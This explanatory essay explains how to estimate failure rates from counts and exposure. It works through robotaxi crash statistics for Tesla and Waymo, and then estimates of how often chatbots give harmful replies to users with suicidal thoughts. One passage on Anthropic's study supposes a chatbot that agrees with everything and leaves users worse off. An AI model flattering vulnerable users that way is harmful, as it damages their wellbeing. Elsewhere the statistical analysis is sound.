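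Crashes per mile don't appear to have risen for Tesla's driverless cars, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than mileage. Filings list six crashes in May and June, the first months with any, and 18 from July to September. According to Tencent's report, cumulative driverless mileage grew eightfold in the third quarter, which implies about 250,000 miles by the end of June and 1.75 million in the next three months. The rate fell from about 24 crashes per million miles to about 10, though six crashes are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

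Tesla emphasises serious outcomes. In July its AI chief cited more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Dow objected that government documents already listed at least 17 incidents by May. Driverless crashes first appear in the May filings, so most of those incidents must have happened with a monitor on board and shouldn't be counted against the 380,000 miles. The six driverless crashes from May and June should be counted, but nobody can check Tesla's claim without a definition of "notable".

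The company's first robotaxi safety report, in October, was more specific. It reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles, according to a machine-written brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four with airbag deployments over the same distance. Nine is a reasonable baseline, because Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in Austin, where Tesla does most of its driverless driving, would give about ten. It may be slightly high, because the robotaxis don't run between midnight and 6 a.m., when driving is riskier.

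The claim of no injuries is harder to accept. According to a federal filing, a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 mph, and a passenger afterwards reported seeking medical care. The incident catalogue behind The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists it as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may not regard hitting a pothole as a collision, or may not accept the passenger's account. Waymo's any-injury measure includes alleged injuries, so a comparison with Waymo should count this one. One injury crash where nine were expected would still be a good result, but it would not show that Tesla matches Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have had only about two.

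Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering the robotaxi, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. Tesla told NHTSA that the automated system was engaged in all five, and in two of them only the written account mentions the remote operator. A passenger would want the rate to include these crashes, because the service relies on remote operators. An engineer studying the software should list them separately, along with the reason the car needed help.

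Headlines about the Cybercab, Tesla's new purpose-built robotaxi, combine different kinds of driving too. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of the eight happened during driverless service, those four all at about 5 mph or less, and both injury crashes happened in tests with a driver. Dividing all eight by the driverless service's mileage would double the service's crash rate.

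Outsiders can also check whether the mileage is plausible. NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026), a summary of a petition about speeding in school zones, estimates that there are 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. In its best week by late October, the fleet drove 558,000 driverless miles, or about 80 miles per car per day, which is easy for a taxi. The estimate of 1,000 cars may include some with safety drivers, and this rough check would catch only a large exaggeration.

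### Questions for any company's failure rate

- What is the least serious event the company counts, and does the baseline use the same threshold?
- If a person takes over just before a failure, when does the company stop attributing it to the system?
- Do the failures and the exposure cover the same systems, places and dates?
- How much of the use was easy, and is there a separate rate for the difficult part?
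- Were people supervising the system or operating it remotely?
- Which parts of the baseline come from independent records, and which from the company's own customers?
- Have the definitions changed since the last report, and has the company recalculated the older figures?
- Can an outsider find the same failures in an official record and read what happened?

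## How much exposure a conclusion needs

Every crash count depends partly on chance. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. If the same cars drove the same distance again, they might be in one such crash or six. An analyst has to work out how far chance could have moved a rate before drawing a conclusion from it.

### The Poisson model

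The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The table gives the chances for a fleet expected to have three crashes.

| Crashes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
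|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 15% | 22% | 22% | 17% | 10% | 8% |

The analyst knows the count but not the long-run average. The exact Poisson interval, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives the range of averages that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. For three crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, because a true average of 0.6 would give only a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes, and a true average of 8.8 would give only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

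Human drivers would have had about 58 of these crashes over the same distance. Dividing both limits by 58 puts Waymo's true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the published 95% reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, if the baseline is right.

| Events counted | 95% interval | Limits compared with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 97% lower to 457% higher |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 79% lower to 192% higher |
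| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 52% lower to 84% higher |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 33% lower to 43% higher |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 19% lower to 22% higher |
| 183 | 157 to 212 | 14% lower to 16% higher |

The last row is roughly Waymo's count of crashes with any injury, over the same miles as its three serious ones. Precision depends on the number of events, so the same mileage can be ample for one outcome and far too small for another. For counts above about 30, the margin of error is close to 1.96 ÷ √(number of events), so halving it takes four times as many events.

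### The rule of three

A count of zero can still give an upper limit on the rate. In the table of chances, a fleet that can expect three crashes has none only 5% of the time. If a fleet has had no events in n miles, 3 ÷ n is therefore a reasonable upper limit, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event with more than 95% probability. Solving e^(−rate × n) = 0.05 gives the exact figure, 2.996 ÷ n.

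This limit is one-sided, meaning it bounds only how high the rate could be. An interval that leaves 2.5% at each end has an upper limit of 3.7 ÷ n, so an analyst should state which one a figure uses.

Tesla's driverless cars, for example, had no airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles, where the company expected four from human drivers. By the rule of three, the cars' rate is probably below three-quarters of the human rate. This is decent evidence that they are safer than the average driver on this measure, but it doesn't show how much safer. A fleet with Waymo's rate of airbag crashes would have about a 40% chance of driving that far without one.

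In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

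That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars that really were 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power). Cars only 5% safer would need 215 billion. They concluded that developers couldn't prove safety before release by test driving alone.

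The test requires billions of miles mostly when the assumed improvement is small. If robotaxis really caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would be enough. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with two or fewer would pass the test. The robotaxis would be expected to cause about 1.3 deaths, so they would have an 87% chance of passing.

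A stricter standard requires even more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets the target at half of a human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that vehicles meet this target takes 422 million miles without a death, which the paper doubles to 844 million as a safety factor.

### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a driverless Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. An online list, *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. There may have been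 other fatal crashes, but probably not many, because Waymo counts only about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. That count could omit crashes without a police report.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The human figure is 1.09, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from less than a tenth to more than twice as deadly as human drivers. The comparison is also crude, because the human figure counts people killed on all roads, including freeways, while Waymo's counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and publishes no separate comparison of deaths.

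If there were no third fatal crash, Waymo would need about 580 million miles in total to bring its one-sided upper limit down to 1.09. At the current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, reaching that total would take another year and a half.

### When failures come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. In April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down in Wuhan, leaving cars stopped across the city, some on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. Those crashes shared a cause, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

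Analysts can check for clusters by comparing the variance of the monthly counts with their average. For Poisson events at a steady rate, the two should be about equal. If the variance is several times the average, the failures are clustering or the rate is changing.

Tests have the same problem when they repeat each scenario many times. Suppose a developer writes 25 scenarios and runs a system 100 times on each. If the system mishandles a scenario once, it will probably mishandle it again, so the hundredth run adds little. The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes:

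design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, the runs are effectively independent, while if ρ is 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way, so 100 runs give no more information than one. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. The table uses ρ = 0.3.

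| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 30.7 | 81 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 300.7 | 83 |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 3.7 | 676 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |

Running the same 25 scenarios ten times as often adds almost no information, while spreading the original 2,500 runs over 250 scenarios makes them about eight times as informative. The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so the interval for the first test should be about 5.5 times as wide as the one for 2,500 independent runs.

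The usual sign of this problem is that a few scenarios account for most of the failures. If a system fails 125 of the 2,500 runs and the runs are independent, each scenario should have about five failures. If nearly all the failures come from two scenarios, the correlation is high.

A test with no failures is harder to judge because ρ can't be estimated from its results. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.12% for 2,500 independent runs and 3.7% for 81. An analyst who has no estimate of ρ from a similar test can cautiously count each of the 25 situations as one trial, which gives a limit of about 12%. Even this limit applies only to situations like those the developer chose.

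### Small subgroups

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in each of three cities, but the evidence for that figure varies widely from city to city.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Upper limit for Waymo, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
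| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

The Los Angeles result is strong. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes there.

Small samples can also make a fleet look bad. In the IIHS result for Austin, Waymo had two crashes where human drivers would have had 1.9. The interval runs from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate, so the result is compatible with Waymo crashing far less or far more often than human drivers.

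The more subgroups an analyst examines, the more false alarms they should expect. If a fleet were no different from human drivers in any of 20 subgroups, about one would still show a significant difference at the 95% level by chance. When a report gives a percentage for one city or crash type without the number of events, readers have reason to ask for that number.

When there are very few events, mistakes in the analysis can also matter a great deal. In July 2026, a research group at New York's Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars had a "significantly higher rate" of serious or fatal crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles (quoted in Miller, 2026). The group retracted the report after Waymo pointed out flaws, and its revised version found 87% fewer such crashes (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

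### Repeated looks and convenient stopping points

A 95% confidence level applies when the analyst fixed the test's length in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that extending a failed road test raises the chance of a false positive above its stated level.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, and its operator sets a test of 275 million miles without a death. The fleet has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it fails, the operator extends the test to 435 million miles and allows one death, which on its own would also give a 5% chance of passing. The chance of passing at either stage is 7.6%. A second extension, to 578 million miles with two deaths allowed, raises that chance to 9.4%. Treating Waymo's 580 million miles as a 5% test likewise understates the chance of passing by luck, because nobody would have chosen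 that distance before knowing about the two deaths.

Analysts who want to check the data several times can set a stricter threshold for each check, so that the combined chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Repeated checks matter most for results that have only just become significant. They hardly matter for Waymo's advantage in injury crashes because it is so large.

Checking a cumulative result repeatedly can also create an apparent trend. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected of human drivers after 170 million miles, 94% fewer after 220 million and 95% fewer after 271.3 million. Waymo's total seems to have stayed at about three crashes throughout, while the number expected of human drivers rose from 38 to 58. At Waymo's earlier rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes in the last 100 million miles was about 1.8, with a 17% chance of none. The rising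 percentage is therefore weak evidence that the cars improved, and late police reports could still add a crash.

A company can also make its record look better by choosing when to stop counting. If it publishes only after a long stretch without a crash, its reported crash rate will usually be lower than its true average. Irregular publication dates and periods that end just before a known crash are signs of this. Waymo has less room to choose its end dates because its updates follow the federal reporting schedule.

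### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the count, but usually not for error in the baseline. Kalra and Paddock treated the rate for human drivers as known, and acknowledged that this made their mileage figures too low. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, many crashes go unreported, and the rate changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

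The human sample is usually large enough. Waymo tested this by comparing an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles with hypothetical human populations of different sizes. Once the humans had driven more than about 100 million miles, additional miles barely changed the interval. A larger sample doesn't reduce systematic errors, however.

For example, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes has an interval of about 79% to 85% from chance in its own count. Removing the correction for unreported human crashes lowers the reduction to 74%, well outside that interval. The baseline is therefore a larger source of doubt than chance for injury crashes, but chance still matters more for serious injuries. Chance in the count alone puts Waymo's serious-injury rate anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate, and if the baseline of 58 were 40% too high, the upper limit would rise to 21%.

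When the baseline is rough, a narrow interval around the comparison is therefore a warning sign. The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible baselines and publish the results beside the interval.

### New software versions

Companies also change the software while they are measuring its risk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* argues that each software release can change the risk abruptly, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. Miles driven by last year's software are therefore only indirect evidence about the current release.

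Suppose an old version had 9 crashes in 90 million miles and a new one has had 5 in 10 million. The new version's rate is 0.5 crashes per million miles, five times the old one's, but the pooled rate is 0.14, which looks fine. If the two versions were equally safe, the chance of five or more crashes in the new version's first 10 million miles would be about 0.4%. A plot of cumulative crashes against cumulative miles would show the change as a bend at the release date.

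Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles. It argues that splitting them would leave too few events to analyse, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that IIHS similarly pools different manufacturers' automatic brakes. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far. Whether the latest release is safe is a separate question, for which Waymo relies on pre-release checks.

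Frequent releases can keep the exposure for any one version small, because the count restarts with each release. At Waymo's recent pace, a version that lasted a month would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have about 11 at its usual rate, which is enough to show that the version has a lower injury crash rate than the average driver. For serious injuries, even a month with none would only put the upper limit on the version's rate at 84% of the human rate. For deaths, a month with none would put the limit at about 16 times the human rate.

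Insurers have a compromise between discarding the old evidence and treating it as new, called partial pooling. It takes a weighted average of the new version's own rate and the average of related versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* derives this weight for cities, and the same reasoning can apply to software:

weight on own record = N × τ² ÷ (N × τ² + 1)

N is the number of events in the version's own record, and τ (tau) measures how much the rates typically differ between versions, on a logarithmic scale. If τ is 0.5, a typical difference is a factor of about 1.6. Suppose a new version has 12 crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.2 per million, and earlier versions averaged 0.6. The new version's own rate gets a weight of 3 ÷ 4, and the weighted average of the two rates' logarithms gives an estimate of about 1.0 per million. With only one crash, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate would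 depend mostly on the older versions.

In the paper's own test on 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, partial pooling predicted much better than treating each city separately. But the method assumes that the new version resembles the old ones about as much as they resembled each other. A complete redesign breaks that assumption, and a rare fault that no earlier version had may break it too.

Carrying over old evidence is easiest to defend when the update couldn't have affected the failure being counted, as with a change to the passengers' booking app. For changes to the driving software, the developer can run both versions on the same recorded situations and see whether they behave alike where that failure could occur. If the last ten updates each left the injury rate about the same, an eleventh of similar size probably will too. That reasoning is weaker for deaths, because the cars wouldn't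 have driven far enough under any of the ten to reveal a change in the death rate.

When engineers fix a fault that caused a crash, the crash and the miles driven before the fix should either both stay in the calculation or both come out. A developer may argue that the crash no longer counts, but removing it while keeping the miles would lower the rate without any new miles to show that the fix works.

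## Estimating rates of harm from chatbots

When a chatbot gives a suicidal person a harmful reply, often nobody else reads it, whereas a crash leaves damage that other people can see. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so police files are unlikely to contain them either. An analyst who wants a failure rate has to estimate both the numerator and the denominator from indirect figures.

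Mengesha and colleagues considered conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

### Rebuilding the estimate

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, about 18% of them in the United States. Its share of visits to the main AI sites fell from roughly 75% to 60%. Dividing its US users by that share gives the total for all chatbots, which was about 34 million a week at the start (140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75) and 243 million at the end.
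2. Multiply by the share at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put this at around 0.15% of users active in a given week. That makes about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
3. Add up the weeks in each year, counting one conversation per person per week. This is the exposure.
4. Multiply by the share of replies that OpenAI would class as undesired. Mengesha and colleagues assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

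The table shows the result. The split within 2025 is approximate and assumes that the number of users grew steadily.

| Period | Relevant conversations | Share with an undesired reply | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
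| All of 2025 | 12.0 million | 33% | 4.0 million |

Exposure tripled and harm rose by two-thirds, so harm per conversation fell by about 45%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore class the trend as "mitigating", their term for rising exposure with falling harm per use.

Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the yearly totals don't show that it fell sharply after July 2025. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations peaked at about 630,000 that month and fell to about 120,000 in December, below the 2024 average of 200,000 a month. About four-fifths of the 2025 total came before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

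They give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights come from a simulation that varied all four figures independently, assuming that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when some simulations show a rise and others a fall, which lowers the weight for "mitigating". Without that adjustment, the same inputs give roughly an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell and a 14% chance that it rose.

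### How much depends on OpenAI's tests

The four figures aren't independent, however, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies. Any error in exposure therefore carries over into harm and cancels out of the rate. If the true share of users at risk were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, exposure and harm would both double, and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. User numbers affect the rate only by determining how much of 2025's use came after the chatbots improved. If user numbers had not grown during the year, the 2025 rate would have been 40%.

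The trend therefore depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8%, which come from OpenAI's assessments of its own models. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 77% of replies acceptable from the August 2025 version and 91% from the October version. The remaining 23% and 9% are close to the 20% and 8% that Mengesha and colleagues used.

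OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably much too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test ones, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The 45% fall would be unchanged if the tests overstated the error rate by the same factor in both years.

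OpenAI published two more sets of results for the same two versions, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and, 16 days later, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The results depend a good deal on the test.

| Test | Undesired, August version | Undesired, October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, October post | 23% | 9% | 61% fewer |
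| Self-harm intent, October addendum | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% fewer |
| Self-harm instructions, October addendum | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% fewer |
| Self-harm intent, November addendum | 10.7% | 10.7% | None |
| Self-harm instructions, November addendum | 14.2% | 5.7% | 60% fewer |

One document reports that the update nearly halved failures for self-harm intent, while the next reports that it made no difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against comparing scores across cards, because the policies, graders and test conversations change.

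Real conversations provide better evidence of the improvement. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies about self-harm became 65% less common in them after the update, which fits the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But results on difficult tests don't always change in the same direction as results in real use. In tests of how models respond to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as its predecessor (11.7% against 5.6%), while early measurements from real use showed a slight improvement. The real-use measurements came from small trials and had wide margins of error.

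The biggest assumed improvement, from 60% to 20%, came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Mengesha and colleagues say the 60% rests on simplifying assumptions and give no calculation. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the October version's share was 8%, GPT-4o's would be about 17%. The table shows how much the trend depends on GPT-4o's share.

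| Assumed undesired share for GPT-4o | Harmful conversations, 2024 | Harmful conversations, 2025 | Change in harm per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | Down 45% |
| 17% | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | Down 15% |
| 12% | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | About the same |

The second and third rows imply that the first version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. That may be wrong, since the clinicians and the automated graders judged different sets of replies. Even so, the evidence is much stronger for an improvement in autumn 2025 than for a 45% fall between the two years.

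A reply can also be undesired without being harmful. OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines as undesired, which could include a sympathetic answer that should have mentioned a helpline. Even clinicians find replies hard to judge. When OpenAI had them grade the same replies, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Other companies and teenagers

The estimate treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. This assumption mattered less in early 2024, when ChatGPT had most of the market, than in late 2025, when other companies had about 40%. As of May 2026, Google hadn't said what share of Gemini's users have such conversations. If the other companies had about 35% of use in 2025 and their chatbots didn't improve at all, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, and the fall since 2024 would shrink to a little under 30%.

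Failure rates vary even among one company's models. In 2026, OpenAI reported scores from 0.81 to 0.96 on self-harm tests of four voice models, so the worst model failed nearly five times as often as the best.

The lack of separate figures for teenagers is a bigger gap. In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. The characters in companion apps tend to validate what users say. Character.AI, the largest of these apps, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. If these apps give worse replies than ChatGPT, the rate for teenagers could have risen while the average fell.

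OpenAI now tests its models separately on conversations with under-18s, and GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor in all six categories, including self-harm. But these test conversations are difficult cases too, and the company says the scores aren't estimates of how often the models fail in typical use.

### From a weekly share to a yearly one

The 0.15% is a share of one week's users, and people often misread it as the share of all users who are ever at risk. The yearly share depends on how often the same people come back:

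- If the same people have these conversations every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%.
- If every user has the same 0.15% chance each week, regardless of earlier weeks, the yearly share is 1 − 0.9985^52, or about 7.5%.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since suicidal thoughts often last for more than a week but seldom all year. If each affected person had such conversations in four weeks of the year, the yearly share would be 52 × 0.15% ÷ 4, or about 2%. These figures assume that nobody starts or stops using ChatGPT during the year.

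OpenAI could narrow the range by also publishing a monthly share. A figure near 0.15% would mean mostly the same people return each week, while one near 0.6% would mean mostly new people appear. Until then, the weekly share can't reliably be compared with a survey that asks about suicidal thoughts in the past year.

The same uncertainty affects the exposure estimate, because the 12 million "conversations" in 2025 are person-weeks. They could represent 12 million people counted in one week each, or as few as 365,000 people, the number counted in the busiest week. Someone who had five such conversations in a week counts once, and someone whose single conversation lasted three weeks counts three times.

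Even a perfect count of conversations would miss some harm, because the warning signs can be spread across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a user may show subtle signs of distress in one conversation and later, in another, make a request that looks harmless without that context. A reviewer who judged each conversation separately might find neither harmful. To measure this kind of harm, it is better to count people and follow them over time.

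The 0.15% includes some false alarms, which OpenAI says it has to accept to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 0.10% of users are at risk, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and 40% of those flags would be false alarms. A tiny error rate among ordinary users can therefore greatly inflate the estimate of a rare problem.

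### What the incident databases gave

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the two main news-based collections for the same harm. A language model found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and self-harm, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Duplicates are common in the OECD monitor partly because its software groups articles about an event only within a four-day window. A death, the family's lawsuit months later and the company's reply can each become a separate entry.

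The search found only two harms in the AI Incident Database for 2024, compared with the inflated total of 10,014 to 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the increase. One covers chatbot characters that promote harm, and the other covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The second entry counts people who may have been in danger before ChatGPT replied, so it measures exposure and doesn't belong in the numerator. Including it also means that part of the database's supposed minimum came from the same company as the main estimate.

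Excluding composite entries and safety tests, the database had two cases in 2024 and six in 2025. Individual cases therefore tripled in both collections, as did estimated exposure, which would mean that harm per conversation stayed level. But the numbers are far too small to test the estimate. For a rise from two cases to six, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from an 82% fall to a tenfold increase. Press attention to chatbot suicides may also have made reporting more likely.

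Dividing the six cases by the 4 million harmful conversations also doesn't give the chance that someone reports a harm. News stories mostly cover deaths and serious injuries, while the estimate counts bad replies, most of which probably don't lead to an injury.

### Sampling real conversations

A company could answer most of these questions by taking a random sample of its own conversations. Suppose it draws a million, and its software flags 1,500 as being about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Reviewers read 300 of the flagged conversations and find that 180 are relevant, including 9 in which the chatbot replied harmfully. Scaled up to all 1,500, this gives 900 relevant conversations and 45 with harmful replies, or 5% of the relevant ones. With only 9 harmful cases in the sample, the true rate could be from about 2% to 9%.

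The reviewers should also check some of the 998,500 conversations that the software didn't flag. If they read 10,000 and find one that is relevant, the software probably missed about 100. But because that estimate is based on a single case, the true number could be from 3 to about 560. A rate based only on flagged conversations could be misleading if the software tends to miss subtle cases and the chatbot handles those worse.

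The published studies fall short of this. OpenAI reported a 65% improvement in real conversations but not the rate before or after it, so outsiders can't work out the number of harmful replies. Its May 2026 update reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but that figure came from difficult internal tests, and the update gave no new figure for how common such conversations are.

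Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied real conversations with an automated tool that protected users' privacy. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons such as refusing to support self-harm. Whether that is often enough depends on how many users asked for something dangerous: a rate near 10% would be good if about 10% of them did, but bad if 20% did. Anthropic has since described how Claude performs in evaluations on suicide and self-harm.

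Anthropic also found that users typically sounded more positive as these conversations went on. This is some evidence of benefit, but it only covers their mood while they are talking to Claude. A chatbot that agreed with everything might also cheer people up but leave them worse off later.

To produce a rate that outsiders could use, a company would need to publish how many conversations it sampled, how many were relevant and how many had harmful replies, with separate figures for teenagers. Having an independent clinician grade some of the replies would also help.

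### Lawsuits and surveys

Lawsuits can reveal far more about a single case than news stories can, because courts can order companies to hand over conversations. But lawsuits are a poor way to count cases, because most nonfatal harm will never reach a court. To sue, a family has to find the conversations, suspect that the chatbot played a part and find a lawyer.

Filing dates also depend on legal strategy. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a court combined a number of cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and lawyers said they would file more. A sudden later rise in filings could reflect harm from several earlier years.

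Surveys are more useful for the denominator because they can cover every company's products and ask about age. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, though more than 200 times as large, because mental health support includes advice about everyday stress, while OpenAI counted only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues' question is narrower than the survey's but broader than OpenAI's count, since it includes people who seek help with self-harm or suicidal thoughts but have no plan. Their exposure estimate may therefore be too low.

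A survey could also ask people whether a chatbot had made them feel better or worse. It would probably miss the worst outcomes, because it can't reach people who have died, and people in a crisis may be less likely to answer.

### An index of incidents and use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure like deaths per vehicle mile for generative AI. No single pair of figures was adequate, so in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper on insuring AI, they combined several series into an incident index and a usage index, setting each series to 1 in 2023 where the data allowed.

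The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double.

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. When they left out two at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations, and they attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

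These checks show that no single series is responsible for the result, but they can't correct for a problem that several series share. For example, newspapers may lose interest in chatbot mistakes as they become routine, and businesses rarely publicise their own AI failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database has grown. That would lower the ratio even if chatbots were no safer.

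The estimated rate of harm also depends on which usage figure is used. Business spending on AI models grew 25-fold while entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. But most of the recorded incidents involve consumers, who account for little of that spending. The amount of text processed is also a weak measure of exposure. Newer models generate long hidden chains of reasoning before they answer, so the amount of text can multiply without any more people asking for help.

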